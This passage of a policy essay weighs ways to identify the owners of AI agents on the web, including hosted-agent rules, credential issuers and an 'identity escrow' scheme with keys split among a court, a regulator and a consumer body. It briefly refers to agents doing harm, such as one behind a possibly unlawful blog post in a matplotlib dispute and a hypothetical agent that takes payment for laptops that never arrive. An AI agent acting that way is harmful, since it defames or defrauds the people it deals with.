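A duty to identify agents is easiest to enforce against companies that host them. A regulator can fine a company with a million customers, but someone running OpenClaw on a laptop can edit the software to remove the identification. Strict rules for hosted agents might therefore push abusive users towards self-hosted ones.

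Supporters may still prefer compulsory identification because, if every hosted agent had a known owner, investigators could concentrate on the rest. But sites would then treat honest people who host their own agents with more suspicion. Many of these people have good reasons for self-hosting, such as keeping medical records off a company's servers.

The owner of a self-hosted agent could get a credential from an independent issuer. But sites must accept the issuer, and a few firms could end up deciding which issuers are accepted. If Cloudflare, for instance, removed a small company's agent from its directory by mistake, that agent might lose access to a large part of the web at once.

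Website certificates suggest that low cost doesn't solve this by itself. The non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued them free since 2015, so price no longer keeps small sites out, but browser makers still decide which issuers their browsers trust. These certificates prove control of a domain, which a program can check at almost no cost, whereas checking who owns a company takes more work.

Defenders of large private issuers say that someone has to exclude careless issuers, since a credential from an issuer that never checks anything is worthless. A law could keep that benefit and limit the large issuers' power by publishing the criteria for issuers, requiring large sites to accept any issuer that meets them, and giving rejected agents a right of appeal. This would add cost and delay, and it would make the state the final gatekeeper, which dissidents may consider worse than leaving that role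 to a company such as Cloudflare.

### Identity in escrow

*Identity escrow* is a compromise in which an agent's owner stays anonymous unless the agent does harm. Car number plates work similarly in many countries: anyone can write down the number, but only certain authorities can look up the owner. For an agent, it could work like this:

1. The owner proves their identity to a registrar.
2. The registrar encrypts the owner's name so that nobody can read it without at least two of three keys. A court, a privacy regulator and a consumer organisation each hold one.
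3. The registrar signs a credential containing a random number and the encrypted name, then deletes its own copy of the name.
4. The agent shows the credential to the laptop buyer, who checks the registrar's signature and saves the credential.
5. If the laptops never arrive, the buyer takes the credential and the evidence to the court. If the court agrees that the case is serious enough, it asks one of the other two bodies to help it decrypt the name.

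The registrar can issue an owner several credentials with different numbers, and encrypt the name differently in each one, so that sites can't use them to track the owner. The buyer doesn't have to rely on the sales company to reveal its customer's name. Unlike Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms, these credentials can lead a victim to the cheat's real name.

Splitting the keys makes a leak less likely. Suppose each body has a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen. If one body held the only key, the chance of a leak would be 1%. If three bodies each held a key, any two keys were needed, and the thefts were independent, the chance would be 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The improvement is smaller if all three use the same software, because a thief could then exploit one flaw to steal several keys.

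The scheme also depends on step 3. If the registrar secretly keeps the names, splitting the keys protects nobody. An audit can make this less likely but can't prove that no copy exists.

Escrow would have suited the matplotlib case if GitHub had required such credentials from agents. Shambaugh could have asked a court to reveal the owner, though he would have had to show that the blog post was unlawful, not just unpleasant. Escrow would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't registered those agents for use on the open internet. It also would not have helped the Australian government, which had no reason to ask for a name before OpenAI provided one.

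Escrow is also too slow to stop an agent that is doing harm now, because a court may take weeks to decide. An emergency contact address would help, as would the duty Cloudflare's proposal places on operators to act against abusive users. Combining a contact address with escrow would give supporters of compulsory identification much of what they want for recall and redress, while most owners would never have to give their name to a counterparty.

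The hardest choice is who holds the keys. If all three bodies are in one country, its government could order them to reveal a whistleblower's name. If they are in three countries, it would be much harder for any one government to get the name, but the laptop buyer might have to persuade authorities in two countries before it could sue over a missing $10,000.
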